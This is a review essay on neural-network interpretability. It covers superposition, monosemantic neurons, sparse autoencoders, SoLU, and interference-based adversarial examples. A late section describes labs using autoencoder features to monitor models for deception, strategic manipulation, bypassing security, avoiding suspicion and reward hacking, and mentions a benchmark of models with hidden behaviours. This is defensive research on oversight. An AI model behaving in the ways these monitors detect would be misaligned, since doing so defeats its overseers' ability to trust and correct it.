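The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. As in the pentagon, the negative biases cancel weak interference. In one highly monosemantic network, the monosemantic neurons output zero until their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, this threshold fell to about 0.3, because a weak signal was then less likely to be interference.

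Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the biases near −1, so low that no neuron was active. Such a network can't learn, because small changes to its weights don't affect its output, so they also made the biases shrink slowly towards zero. Once some neurons became active, the network could learn normally. They turned the shrinking off for the second half of training so that the final network was a solution to the original problem. At every learning rate they tried, this produced highly monosemantic networks with a loss comparable to before. A penalty on the size of the activations worked about as well, but it hurt performance when it was too strong.

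About 65 polysemantic neurons remained in the steered networks, one more than the number of inputs. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these neurons together add a little to each feature's output, in proportion to the feature's strength, which improves the network's estimates. They couldn't explain how the highly polysemantic networks work, even though they had chosen all the features themselves. This difference is good evidence that monosemantic neurons make a network easier to understand.

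Extra neurons lowered the loss until there were more neurons than features. Beyond that point they mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. Adding neurons requires many more weights. Each neuron has 64 input weights and 512 output weights, so going from 512 neurons to 1,024 raises the total from about 295,000 to 590,000. Steering towards monosemantic neurons raised the loss slightly with between 256 and 512 neurons and lowered it slightly with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the number of weights by leaving out connections at random, in a pattern fixed throughout training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of compute.

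The method also has limits that would matter in a real model. On a task that required computing absolute values, the starting bias wasn't enough, and the method also needed a high learning rate or slower shrinking of the biases. It is encouraging that the more monosemantic networks had lower loss on that task. When features became so common that about 128 were active at once, twice the number of inputs, almost no monosemantic neurons were left. Nobody knows how many neurons a language model would need to have more neurons than features.

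### More neurons for the same number of weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success with sparse connections. They trained a small network until it had nearly finished learning, then replaced each hidden neuron with two or four sub-neurons. Each of the original neuron's inputs went to exactly one sub-neuron, and every sub-neuron received a copy of the original output weights. To offset these extra weights, they removed the smallest weights in both layers until the network had as many weights as before. They then trained both the split network and the original for the same length of time.

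For example, a network with 512 inputs, 8 hidden neurons and 100 outputs has 4,896 weights, not counting biases. Splitting each neuron into four gives 32 neurons with 128 inputs each. The number of input weights stays at 4,096, but the number of output weights rises from 800 to 3,200, so the method removes the 2,400 smallest weights.

Their simplest task has known features. The input variables come in groups of four, and the right answer is "yes" if all four variables in at least one group are on. With eight groups and eight neurons, the original network was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the split kept groups together, and to 88.7% when it was random.

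The random split helps because it separates groups that used to share a neuron. Kong and colleagues estimate that splitting each neuron in two makes it 128 times rarer for one neuron to receive two complete groups. But it also breaks groups up. In any one neuron, all four variables of a given group have only about a one-in-ten chance of going to the same sub-neuron. With eight neurons, about three of the eight groups would have no sub-neuron that receives all of their variables, which may be why the random split gained less.

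A more realistic test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An existing image model, CLIP, turned each photograph into a list of numbers, from which the small network had to name the class.

| Hidden neurons before splitting | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy after a random split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
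| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The gain is large in tiny networks and almost disappears at 128 neurons. At 32 neurons, a network split four ways matched an ordinary one with 1.2 times as many weights. Splits based on an estimate of which inputs belong together did no better than random ones on these images.

Kong and colleagues argue that the gain shrinks because wider networks have less interference to remove, and that it should persist if the number of features grows along with the network. They tested this by increasing classes and neurons together, from 40 classes with 10 neurons to 100 classes with 25 neurons. The random split gained between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points, with no steady decline. This supports their explanation, but the gains are modest and even the largest of these networks is tiny. In a five-layer network on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs with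 1,000 classes, the gain never exceeded 1.3 points.

Some of the most dramatic results provide little evidence about interference. When Kong and colleagues trained the image-processing layers together with the classifier, the original network with four neurons reached 1.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the split version reached 27%. Guessing among 100 classes would also give 1%, so the original network had failed to train. They also report that neurons' weights were less similar to one another after splitting. This is partly automatic, since two sub-neurons that share no inputs have weights at right angles, and it doesn't show that a person could interpret the sub-neurons.

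A control experiment by Kong and colleagues may explain why random sparsity failed in the earlier toy models. They gave each sub-neuron a random set of inputs without ensuring that the sets were disjoint, so some inputs could go to several sub-neurons and others to none. These networks generally did worse than properly split ones, and with many sub-neurons they did worse than the original network. The random connections that Jermyn and colleagues used didn't guarantee disjoint sets either. The distribution of the weights seems to matter a great deal, as well as their number. Kong and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept and haven't applied it to transformers, though other researchers have since trained transformers with sparse weights.

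### Interference and adversarial examples

A separate argument for removing superposition is that it may make networks easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice or care about, chosen so that the network gives a wrong answer. An attacker can use interference between features to make one. Suppose a network reads a target feature in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and 1,000 unrelated features each overlap with it by 1/64, some positively and some negatively. If an attacker changes each of the 1,000 features by 0.05 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the reading of the target changes by about 0.025. If the attacker chooses each direction to match the sign of the overlap, the errors add up to 1,000 × 0.05/64, or about 0.8. The network then detects a feature that isn't there, although no input feature has changed by more than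 0.05. Training protects a network from the interference that occurs in ordinary data, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't resemble that data.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using the 2022 toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks and controlled how much superposition developed by varying how often features were active, from always to 10% of the time. For each input, they looked for a harmful change no larger than a tenth of the size of a typical input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features had settled into opposite pairs. Training networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs made them less vulnerable and also reduced superposition.

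Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making a classifier more robust reduces its superposition, not the reverse. They took versions of ResNet18, a standard classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a robust network may ignore fine detail in the image, so its activations may vary in fewer ways and be easier to rebuild, however much its features overlap. They also found that a strong attack raised the number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, which fits an attack that works through many features at once. A weaker, single-step attack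 raised it only to 128.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more exact prediction. Their network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and picks the class with the most evidence. Let wₛ and wₜ be the directions of the true class and of the class the attacker wants, and let W be the compressing matrix. The most effective small change to the input is then proportional to

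Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The attack therefore changes the evidence for any third class i in proportion to wᵢ·(wₜ − wₛ). If the classes don't overlap, that change is zero, and the attack can only change the evidence for classes s and t.

When Stevinson and colleagues ran a standard attack algorithm, the changes it made to inputs pointed close to the predicted direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When they gave each class its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

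Interference may also explain why attacks on one network often work on another. Networks with different random starting weights arranged features differently when the features occurred independently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. Strong correlations in the data made all the networks arrange the features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks then carried over.

The results on images are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the classifier, then tested whether the overlaps between classes predict how an attack changes the scores of classes it doesn't target. With ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Superposition can therefore cause adversarial examples, but removing it from this layer doesn't eliminate them. Stevinson and colleagues claim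 only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Overlap in earlier layers could account for some of the remaining attacks, but their main experiments don't test that.

They also found that stronger weight decay can increase interference. In an image classifier with ten classes, it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay had the opposite effect in the toy model that Liu and colleagues used to study scaling, because it removed the rare features and, with them, most of the overlap. The classifier had to keep all ten classes. A designer who wants less superposition therefore can't rely on weight decay to have the same effect in every network.

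If interference turns out to be a major cause of adversarial examples in large models, developers would have a practical reason besides interpretability to reduce it. But Gorton and Lewis point out that robustness would then involve an unavoidable tradeoff, because a network without superposition cannot imitate a larger one.

### Who would pay for it

The main objection is that developers compete on performance and won't adopt an architecture that performs worse or needs more compute. There is a general reason to expect worse performance. Training already adjusts every weight to lower the loss, so if the size and architecture stay the same, an added constraint can only leave the best achievable loss unchanged or raise it. The toy results weaken this argument but don't defeat it. Training doesn't reliably find the single best solution, and when several solutions have the same loss, choosing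 the most readable one doesn't raise it. But most of the improvement came with extra neurons, which require more compute.

Extra neurons might not be enough to remove superposition either. The number of useful concepts has no obvious limit, because each finer distinction lowers the loss a little. A wider network might therefore use its new neurons to represent even more features in superposition. The toy tasks can't test this, since they have a fixed list of features. A designer would probably have to discourage superposition as well as make it unnecessary, and the resulting network would leave out the rarest features. It would be less capable, but a list of its features could still be complete, because the missing features would be absent from the network rather than hidden in it.

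Elhage and colleagues knew from the start that reducing polysemanticity might harm performance, so they planned to look for many ways to reduce it and keep any that did no harm. Their activation function avoided that harm only after a change that may have reintroduced superposition. Jermyn and colleagues hoped that sparse layers would make wide networks competitive with narrower dense ones, but reported that their attempt failed.

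Hardware is one obstacle, since the additional neurons take up memory and most chips gain little from scattered zero weights. Some Nvidia chips can take advantage of zeros if two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Kong and colleagues tried this pattern on a network with eight original neurons and got 61.7% on CIFAR-100, nearly matching the 61.9% for an unrestricted split. The original network got 53.9%. But only half of the weights are zero in this pattern, and a network with a neuron for every feature would probably have to be far sparser.

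Another reply is that readable models can be useful even if nobody deploys them. If researchers know what each neuron in a small model represents, they can check whether extraction methods find the same features. They can also learn what to look for in larger models. Elhage and colleagues had made very little progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any language model before they trained more readable ones. Those models gave them an idea of the kinds of features to expect at each depth.

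This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't support much of the original safety argument. A small model may lack the abilities that make a large one dangerous, and a complete list of its features doesn't show that a different model lacks a particular feature. To show that, either the deployed model itself has to be readable, or someone has to extract its features well enough to trust the list.

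## The argument for leaving superposition in place and extracting the features

If researchers extract the features after training, the developer keeps the efficient dense network, and only the people who want to interpret the model have to do the extra work. The method also works on existing models, including deployed ones. Mistakes are easier to correct too. If someone finds a better way to extract features next year, they can apply it to this year's models, whereas fixing a flawed architecture would require training a new model from scratch.

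An architecture without superposition would probably need more compute every time anyone ran it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) points out that the compute for extraction is mostly needed only once. One training run produces millions of features, and finding the relevant ones for a given question then usually takes one or a few prompts. Extraction can also find features that nobody thought to look for. A linear probe, the older alternative, is a detector that a researcher trains on examples of one concept, so it finds only that concept.

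Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, turned to extraction after concluding that sparse architectures would not give them fully monosemantic language models.

### Why overlapping features can be recovered

Features can be extracted from superposition only because few of them are active at once. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a million features, each activation vector gives 4,096 equations for a million unknown strengths, and infinitely many combinations fit the equations alone. Finding the sparse solution is a compressed sensing problem, and Elhage and colleagues also used compressed sensing to bound the number of features.

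Suppose two different sets of k active features produced the same activation vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k directions that cancel exactly. Take the direction with the largest coefficient. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, each of the others can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so together they can cancel at most (2k − 1)μ. When that is less than 1, exact cancellation is impossible, and only one set of k features fits the vector. The condition is therefore

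k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.11, which guarantees a unique answer only when five or fewer features are active. That limit applies to the worst case. For typical sets of features with random directions, choosing the combination with the smallest total strength almost always gives the right answer once the width exceeds roughly 2k·ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active. For 100 active features out of a million, that is about 1,800 dimensions.

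At a width of 4,096, reading each feature separately with a threshold gave about 700 false alarms in the same situation. Solving for all the features together works better because the interference comes from other active features rather than from random noise. Once the solver has identified the active features, it can subtract their effects on the others.

These results apply when the analyst knows the directions, but nobody knows them in a language model. Estimating the directions and the strengths together is called dictionary learning, and it requires more conditions. The activations have to be close to a sum of fixed directions, each feature has to occur often enough in the data, and the dictionary needs enough entries. The features also have to vary separately. If two of them always occur together in the same proportion, the data contain only their sum, and no method can distinguish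 the pair from a single feature.

Nobody can check these conditions directly in a language model, because that would require already knowing the features. The case for extraction therefore depends mostly on its results.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its own input using only a few active units. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at one place in the model for every token. They then train the autoencoder on these vectors, without changing the language model. It has two steps:

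f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first step, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for each candidate feature. The second, the decoder, multiplies each of these numbers by that feature's direction, a column of W_d, and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Together, the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. The columns have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long. One might prefer to penalise the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't follow it.

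For example, three features could share two dimensions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could then be C at strength 1, or A at 0.6 plus B at 0.8. Both equal the vector exactly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.10 for C alone and 0.14 for A and B, so the single feature has the lower loss. Training can find directions in the same way, because if C is common in the data but missing from the dictionary, turning a spare column towards (0.6, 0.8) lowers the loss.

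The encoder has to find these strengths in one step. With b_d set to zero, one set of weights that does so is

f_A = ReLU(x₁ − ¾x₂)

f_B = ReLU(x₂ − 4⁄3 x₁)

f_C = ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.5)

| Active features | x | f_A | f_B | f_C | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C at half strength | (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
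| A and B | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | (1.75, 2) |

The encoder gets the first three rows right, even though there are more features than dimensions. In the fourth, the negative bias that keeps unit C at zero when A or B is active also keeps it at zero when C is weak. In the last row, the encoder outputs a strong C that isn't there and misses B. A better encoder wouldn't fix this, because (1, 1) is also 1.25 times C plus 0.25 times A. That wrong answer has a total strength of 1.5 instead of 2, so its penalty is lower. The recovery condition doesn't cover this case. The largest overlap here is 0.8, so k has to be below 1.125, which means only one feature may be active at a time.

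Bricken and colleagues tried several methods stronger than an autoencoder's one-step encoder, but settled on the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access. An MLP layer also has to extract its features in one step, so an autoencoder should be about as good at this as the model is.

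The penalty also makes features come out weaker than they really are, an effect called shrinkage. For a single feature with true strength s and estimated strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a feature at strength 1 comes out as 0.95. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the autoencoder is trained only for accurate reconstruction. With the same number of active features, it reconstructed activations more accurately than the original version, and the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. A drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated it is. The design is still in use, for example in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studies reasoning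 in language models.

The analyst also has to choose the size of the dictionary, and no size is obviously correct. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of a million features, two related ones in a dictionary of four million, and eleven more specific ones in a dictionary of 34 million. The analyst can't identify the right size by looking for the lowest reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own entry. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, even though it would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature.

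### The first results

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million examples, and 292 more were active on fewer than one in a million.

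Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a mixture of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one sees only their strongest responses. A score above 8 meant that a feature or neuron was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that he usually couldn't even guess what a neuron represented.

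The human ratings are limited evidence, since they come from one member of the research team, who scored only 162 features and neurons. Features also scored higher than neurons in an automated test, but by a smaller margin. In that test, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then predicted which output tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. Its predictions were correct 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

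The tests of individual features are more convincing. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and extracted its features, they found one whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original Arabic feature. Features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as text) gave similar results. Bricken and colleagues chose all four features because simple rules can identify the text they respond to, so these features may not be typical.

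The effects on the output matter most here because an autoencoder learns only from activations, not from what the model does with them afterwards. If a feature that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic output more likely, that effect is independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the transformer's weights and repeated the extraction to check whether the features came from the text alone. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. So training had given the activations structure that the text alone didn't provide.

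### Larger models

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They took activations from the middle of the residual stream and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so inspecting neurons would not have found them.

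Some of the features are quite abstract. One responds to errors in code in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues forced this feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced. Another feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The model described itself as the bridge when they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum.

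Features can also show intermediate steps in a model's computation. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off one feature at a time. The features with the largest effects on the right answer, Sacramento, represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The California feature was only the 97th most active, so a list of the most active features would have been a poor way to find it. Templeton and colleagues admit that this example is somewhat cherry-picked.

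The dictionaries were far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A few broader features can together pick out a particular place, so the information isn't necessarily lost. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the text. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

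Many features in large dictionaries don't work. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the inactive share to 7% in a 16-million-feature dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

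The size of the encoder is a serious problem for the claim that extraction takes little compute. At a width of 4,096, an encoder for 34 million features has about 137 billion weights. Running it on one token takes about as many multiplications as running a dense language model with 137 billion parameters, and the encoder covers only one place in the model. An encoder for a billion features would have about 4 trillion weights. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding all the features with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did. But monitoring only a thousand known features takes very little compute, because it needs only a thousand rows of the original kind of encoder, or about 4 million weights.

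### How much the reconstruction leaves out

Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. We can't tell from this whether the missing part matters. A more direct test is to replace x with x̂ while the language model is running and measure how much worse its predictions get.

In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the benefit of the MLP layer, on a scale where deleting the layer counts as 0% and leaving it intact counts as 100%. A dictionary with 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

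The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% on a similar scale, but this figure makes the reconstruction look much better than it is. Gao and colleagues worked in the residual stream, and setting it to zero erases everything the earlier layers have computed. The model then predicts so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. They therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 took. By this measure, the features leave out a large part of what made GPT-4 better than models trained with less compute.

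Bigger dictionaries would reduce this loss, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that they could best fit their measurements by assuming that some reconstruction error remains no matter how many features are added. Some of the activity may not be a sparse sum of directions. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

The missing part of the activations matters to the analyst but not to users, because it may contribute to the behaviour the analyst is trying to rule out.

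### What laboratories use the features for

Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws, but they stressed that they hadn't shown any of them to be useful for safety. Anthropic has since tried such methods in its safety testing. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested and examined how its behaviour changed. Such experiments need a direction for the concept, which can come from an autoencoder or from labelled examples. In 2026, Anthropic listed sparse autoencoder features among the tools it tried in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

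Anthropic used them on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview, also in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a set of online notes on the model's system card, the company trained an autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that affected its behaviour, including features for strategic manipulation, bypassing security and avoiding suspicion. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and used features for deception, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

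Features can also help another AI system investigate a model. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours that researchers can use to test ways of finding those behaviours. One of its tools uses an autoencoder from the company Goodfire to extract features from Llama 3.3 70B and gives them to an AI agent. The tool runs the model on 50 prompts and takes the 50 most active features at each token. This produces far too many features, so a second language model discards those that concern only syntax, as well as tokens whose features don't fit together.

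None of these uses needs a complete list of features, so incomplete dictionaries are less of an obstacle. When a deception feature becomes active, investigators can read the transcript and judge whether the model was deceiving anyone. If no such feature becomes active, that is much weaker evidence.

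## Whether a new activation function removes superposition or hides it

If each neuron in a model represented one feature, an inactive deception feature would be stronger evidence of honesty. In June 2022, more than a year before *Towards Monosemanticity*, Elhage and colleagues tried to bring language models closer to this by replacing the activation function in their MLP layers with a new one, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). Models using the final version performed as well as ordinary models and had neurons that looked easier to interpret, but some of the superposition may only have moved somewhere the researchers weren't looking.

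### Competition between neurons

Many language models use an activation function called GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

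SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Because of the exponential, the largest inputs take most of the weight, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. The paper gives these examples for a layer of four neurons:

| Input | Output, roughly |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |

A signal on one neuron passes almost unchanged, while a signal spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter. The difference remains when the inputs have the same length: (4, 0, 0, 0) gives an output of length 3.79, and (2, 2, 2, 2) gives one of length 1. This encourages features to line up with single neurons during training.

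SoLU also makes it harder for two features to share a neuron. If we ignore the softmax's denominator, a neuron with input x outputs x·exp(x). If two features each contribute 1 to the input, the neuron outputs 2.7 when either is active alone and 14.8 when both are, far more than the 5.4 from adding their separate outputs. Later layers can't easily correct for such a large difference.

The neurons became much more interpretable, but the models performed worse. With SoLU alone, a model performed about as well as an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models.

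### What LayerNorm lets back in

Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the result by the entries' standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. They added it because they thought the SoLU outputs might have an awkward scale that made training harder.

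"Softmax Linear Units" compares pairs of models, with and without the SoLU activation function, from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. It converts each difference in loss into a difference in size, so a SoLU model scores 1.05 if it matches an ordinary model 5% larger. Every score was between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest model scored 1.01. Training was less than 1% slower with SoLU. Results on seven sets of test questions were similar overall, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Trivia depends on rare facts, where I would expect a loss of superposition to hurt most, but a single test is weak evidence.

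Elhage and colleagues later realised that LayerNorm partly undoes what SoLU does. If one multiplies a vector by a positive number α, its standard deviation also grows by a factor of α, so LN(αx) = LN(x). The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, S = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), and this division therefore has no effect after LayerNorm:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·exp(x) / S) = LN(x·exp(x))

A model trained with the activation function x·exp(x) would behave identically. The denominator changes only the activations before LayerNorm, and the researchers judged the neurons by those activations.

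We can see the effect with four neurons. Let one feature have the direction (4, 0, 0, 0) and another the spread-out direction (1, −1, 1, −1). (The paper's example of (1, 1, 1, 1) wouldn't work here, because subtracting the average turns it into zeros.)

| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
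| Spread-out feature | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Both | (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature is a sixth as long as the single-neuron feature. LayerNorm then gives both a length of 2 and restores the spread-out feature to exactly its original form. When both features are active, the spread-out one almost disappears, and entries that differed by 2 before differ by only 0.01.

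Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are active. Other features have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then enlarges what SoLU suppressed. An analyst who looks only at activations before LayerNorm could easily miss this second tier and believe that the layer has only neuron-aligned features.

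### How people rated the neurons

Three of the paper's authors rated 660 neurons to test whether SoLU makes them easier to interpret. They took 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. The remaining 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. For each neuron, a rater read about 20 passages that strongly activated it and spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The raters didn't know which model a neuron came from.

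In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons of each kind, this gap is more than five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42% (20 neurons versus 25). This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is almost no evidence that SoLU helps in the largest model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognise, or that SoLU's effect may weaken in very deep models.

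The model with only the LayerNorm came out about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so some of the improvement may be due to LayerNorm, although 60 neurons are too few to say how much. All three raters judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, but one judged about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with 40% for the other two. From later conversations, it seemed that this rater had been less willing to ignore weak activations.

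The SoLU models were useful in practice. Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another for numbers that count people. In a late layer, a neuron responds to the token "n" and makes "app" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "nappies". The researchers didn't systematically compare these neurons with those in ordinary models.

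But the ratings cover only strong activations. To look at weaker ones, one author took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples, some from before LayerNorm and some from after, by whether they fit this interpretation. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm, as one would expect if LayerNorm brought suppressed features back. This was an informal test of one neuron, and he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after.

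Elhage and colleagues also later lost confidence in the rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. Researchers who choose architectures by this score may favour ones that move the confusing activity into weak activations.

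A neuron can look monosemantic in this way even without LayerNorm. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute absolute values and found neurons with an input weight of 2 for one feature and −½ for another. The output weights are ½ and 2 respectively, so each feature has the same total effect on its output. But the neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from the feature with the larger input weight, so someone who looked only at those would call the neuron monosemantic.

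### Did performance return because superposition returned?

SoLU reduced the models' performance, and adding LayerNorm restored it. Elhage and colleagues called this the "first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for favouring superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons. They argue that SoLU hurt performance by suppressing superposition, and that at least part of the recovery came from LayerNorm allowing superposition again. Later papers sometimes state this less cautiously. For example, *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) reports as a finding that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm.

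The simplest rival explanation, and the original reason for adding LayerNorm, is that very small outputs may make the network hard to train. The paper's examples have four neurons, but a real layer has thousands. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 4,096 has an input of 4 and all the others have 0. The others together take nearly all of the softmax's weight, so the active neuron outputs only 0.05. Its input must exceed 8.3 before it gets even half of the weight. Training can adapt by making some inputs large and the others strongly negative, but the network may still be hard to train. LayerNorm would fix that whether or not there was any superposition.

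SoLU alone might also harm a network without superposition. Suppose every feature has its own neuron and ten of the 4,096 neurons have an input of 10. Each of the ten outputs about 1.0, compared with 8.4 if it were the only active neuron. The features don't overlap, but SoLU still makes them weaken one another, and real text surely activates many features at once. With LayerNorm, each of the ten is about a third as strong as it would be alone, instead of about a ninth. This could also explain some of the recovery.

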